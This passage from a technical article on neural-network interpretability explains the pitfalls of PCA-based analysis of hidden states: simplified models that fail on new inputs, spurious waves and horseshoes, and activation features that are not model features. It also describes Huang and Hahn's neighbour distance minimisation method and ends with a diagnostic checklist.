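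With only four dimensions, the simplified models made almost the same predictions as the originals on new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the originals remained nearly perfect, but the simplified models often disagreed with them. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that the original used.

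A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified models slightly outperformed the originals on the deeper strings. This simplification did not depend on any sample of hidden states.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They reduced the number of dimensions in one attention head at a time and compared the effect on Java with that on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. The largest gap came from a head that appeared to copy words from earlier in the code. Reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in a new language.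 More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap.

Two things could explain why a simplified network fails on new inputs. The training sample may not vary along directions that matter for those inputs, in which case recomputing the components with a broader sample would help. Or the sample may contain the necessary features, but with too little variance for them to reach the top components, in which case a broader sample might not help. Either way, explained variance and accuracy on familiar inputs are not enough to validate a simplified network. Friedman and colleagues studied only small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain.

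### Waves and horseshoes

Hidden states often come in an order, such as the tokens of a text or the layers of a network. If neighbouring states resemble each other, PCA can produce waves even when nothing in the data oscillates.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied an extreme case. A random walk starts at zero and adds a new random step ξₜ each time:

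xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular. With steps of length one, the dot product of two positions is then roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of their two times. The similarities between positions therefore depend only on time, so every such walk looks nearly the same to PCA. Over n steps, the coordinate along component k is proportional to

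cos(πkt/n),

and the component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The first coordinate moves from one extreme to the other, while the second moves away from its starting value and then returns to it. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, or horseshoe. The start and end of the walk are farther apart in the full space than any other two points, but the walk might seem to have returned to an earlier state because both ends have the same second coordinate.

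Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training. In a ResNet-50 and a linear image classifier, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. The first component of such a walk follows the drift, and the walk traces waves along the others. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so one token's path through the layers would show similar curves if those vectors were nearly perpendicular and similar in length.

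The effect also occurs in data other than random walks. Dyer and Kording discuss a 2023 study by Shinn, which found that PCA produces oscillating components from data that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that occur at different times. Because many datasets produce the same waves, a researcher cannot identify their cause from the waves alone.

Shuffling the order of the states is not a useful control for the shape. PCA ignores order, so shuffling changes only the labels in the plot. There are better ways to check:

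- Simulate random data with the same length and smoothness, and compare the curves and explained variances.
- Use a longer or shorter sequence. A wave caused by smoothness stretches or shrinks to fit, whereas a real seven-token cycle still takes seven tokens.
- Compare separate sequences. Independent random walks give curves of the same shape but along unrelated directions.

The earlier study of sentiment in recurrent networks passes a version of the last test, because independent random walks for 1,000 reviews would not all lie along the same two or three directions. A curve that fails these tests may still contain meaningful turning points, but its shape is not evidence for them.

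### Features of the activations or of the model

Some interpretability researchers object more generally to any method that examines one layer's hidden states in isolation, including PCA and SAEs. They argue that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the states are distributed, instead of features of the model, which are the units the model computes with.

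The directions of greatest variance can mislead, in part because hidden states inherit structure from the data. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x, y) on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve can still appear in the hidden states, although the network never uses it.

Several descriptions may also fit the same hidden states equally well. If a network represents red and blue squares and circles, its hidden states alone are not enough to tell whether later layers use colour and shape separately or respond to each combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four features will tend to assign one to each combination, because only one feature then needs to be active at a time, but the network does not necessarily use this sparser description.

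A high-variance direction can also be a by-product of the network's computation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the network adds them to output |x|. For the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, the hidden states are (0, 3), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 0). The first component, (1, −1)/√2, follows x and explains 83% of the variance. The second, (1, 1)/√2, follows |x| and explains only 17%, but it is the only one that affects the output. With more neurons and a less symmetric function, the direction that affects the output may not match any component.

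One remedy is to apply PCA to gradients instead of hidden states. In this example, the gradient g of the output with respect to the hidden state is (1, 1) for every input, so the top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ is (1, 1)/√2, the direction the network uses. Centring the gradients first would reduce them all to zero, because they are identical. The method also requires a choice of output, and may find directions along which the hidden states never vary. Relevance-weighted components, as in the work on images, avoid such directions by combining gradients with activations.

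Others reply that removing or changing a direction already shows whether the network uses it. This test can expose directions that have no effect, but changing a direction close to one the network uses will also affect the output. Defenders of activation-based methods add that a description can be useful even if it divides the computation differently from the network. Someone looking for red squares may not care whether the network stores colour and shape separately. The objectors answer that the original neurons also contain all the information, so a decomposition has to do more than preserve it. The defenders' best response is that people can understand some decompositions much more easily than neurons.

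Studying the weights alone cannot fully replace studying activations, because one also needs inputs to learn what a direction means. Possible compromises include analysing several layers together or combining activations with weights. The objection to activation-based methods rests mainly on constructed examples, and its supporters do not regard it as proof that these methods must fail.

An untrained network is a useful control for structure that comes from the data. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with the automatic scores researchers use to judge how interpretable SAE features are. A clear theme in a component's top inputs is therefore weak evidence that the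 network has learned the concept.

### Splitting the space by neighbour distance

Huang and Hahn propose an unsupervised alternative to PCA called neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). It divides hidden-state space into perpendicular subspaces, each meant to hold one group of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous token.

Suppose one group has three feature directions in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. Each hidden state combines one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the states lie along three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a vertical plane, which mixes the groups, they spread out and their neighbours are farther away. NDM therefore looks for the rotation that minimises

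(1/N) Σₙ Σₛ D(n, s),

where D(n, s) is the distance from state n to its nearest neighbour within subspace s.

NDM starts with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much the coordinates in one reveal about those in another. It merges two subspaces if they share too much information. In the small network with 40 features, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly without being given the features.

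Huang and Hahn then tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role in the model earlier research had established, including the previous token, the position of a sentence's subject and the last two digits of a year. They swapped one subspace at a time between inputs and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. The table averages the raw effects and two versions adjusted for each subspace's size and variance.

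| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA, lowest-variance components in the smallest subspaces | 0.32 |
| PCA, highest-variance components in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. The comparison somewhat favours NDM, because they report its best settings and gave the other methods the subspace sizes that NDM had found. PCA also had to group its components by variance alone. In two of the five tests, the raw effects were more concentrated with SAE clusters than with NDM.

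Many of the subspaces were easy to interpret. For one occurrence of the token "a", four subspaces encoded the token itself, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. One experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted facts it had learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model normally repeated the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the activation in one 256-dimensional subspace with the activation from a prompt about a made-up person raised this to 100%, apparently by blocking recall of the learned fact. Another, 64-dimensional subspace seemed to affect only the use of information from the prompt.

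NDM's language-model subspaces have at least 32 dimensions, so the method cannot isolate a single direction for something like sentiment. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation, and the method still assumes that groups are perpendicular. The objection about features of the activations also applies to NDM because it uses only hidden states, though the swaps help to answer it for the subspaces tested.

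### A short checklist

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One component explains nearly all the variance | Massive activations | Refit without tokens of extreme norm |
| Points lie along lines at an angle to the components | Overlapping features | Try ICA or an SAE |
| Components change between samples | Close eigenvalues | Compare subspaces using principal angles |
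| The coordinates form waves or a horseshoe | Smooth data | Simulate smooth random data and vary the sequence length |
| An untrained network has the same component | Structure in the data | Use gradients and interventions |
| The top components account for only some of the network's abilities | Important features with low variance | Test each ability separately, including on new kinds of input |
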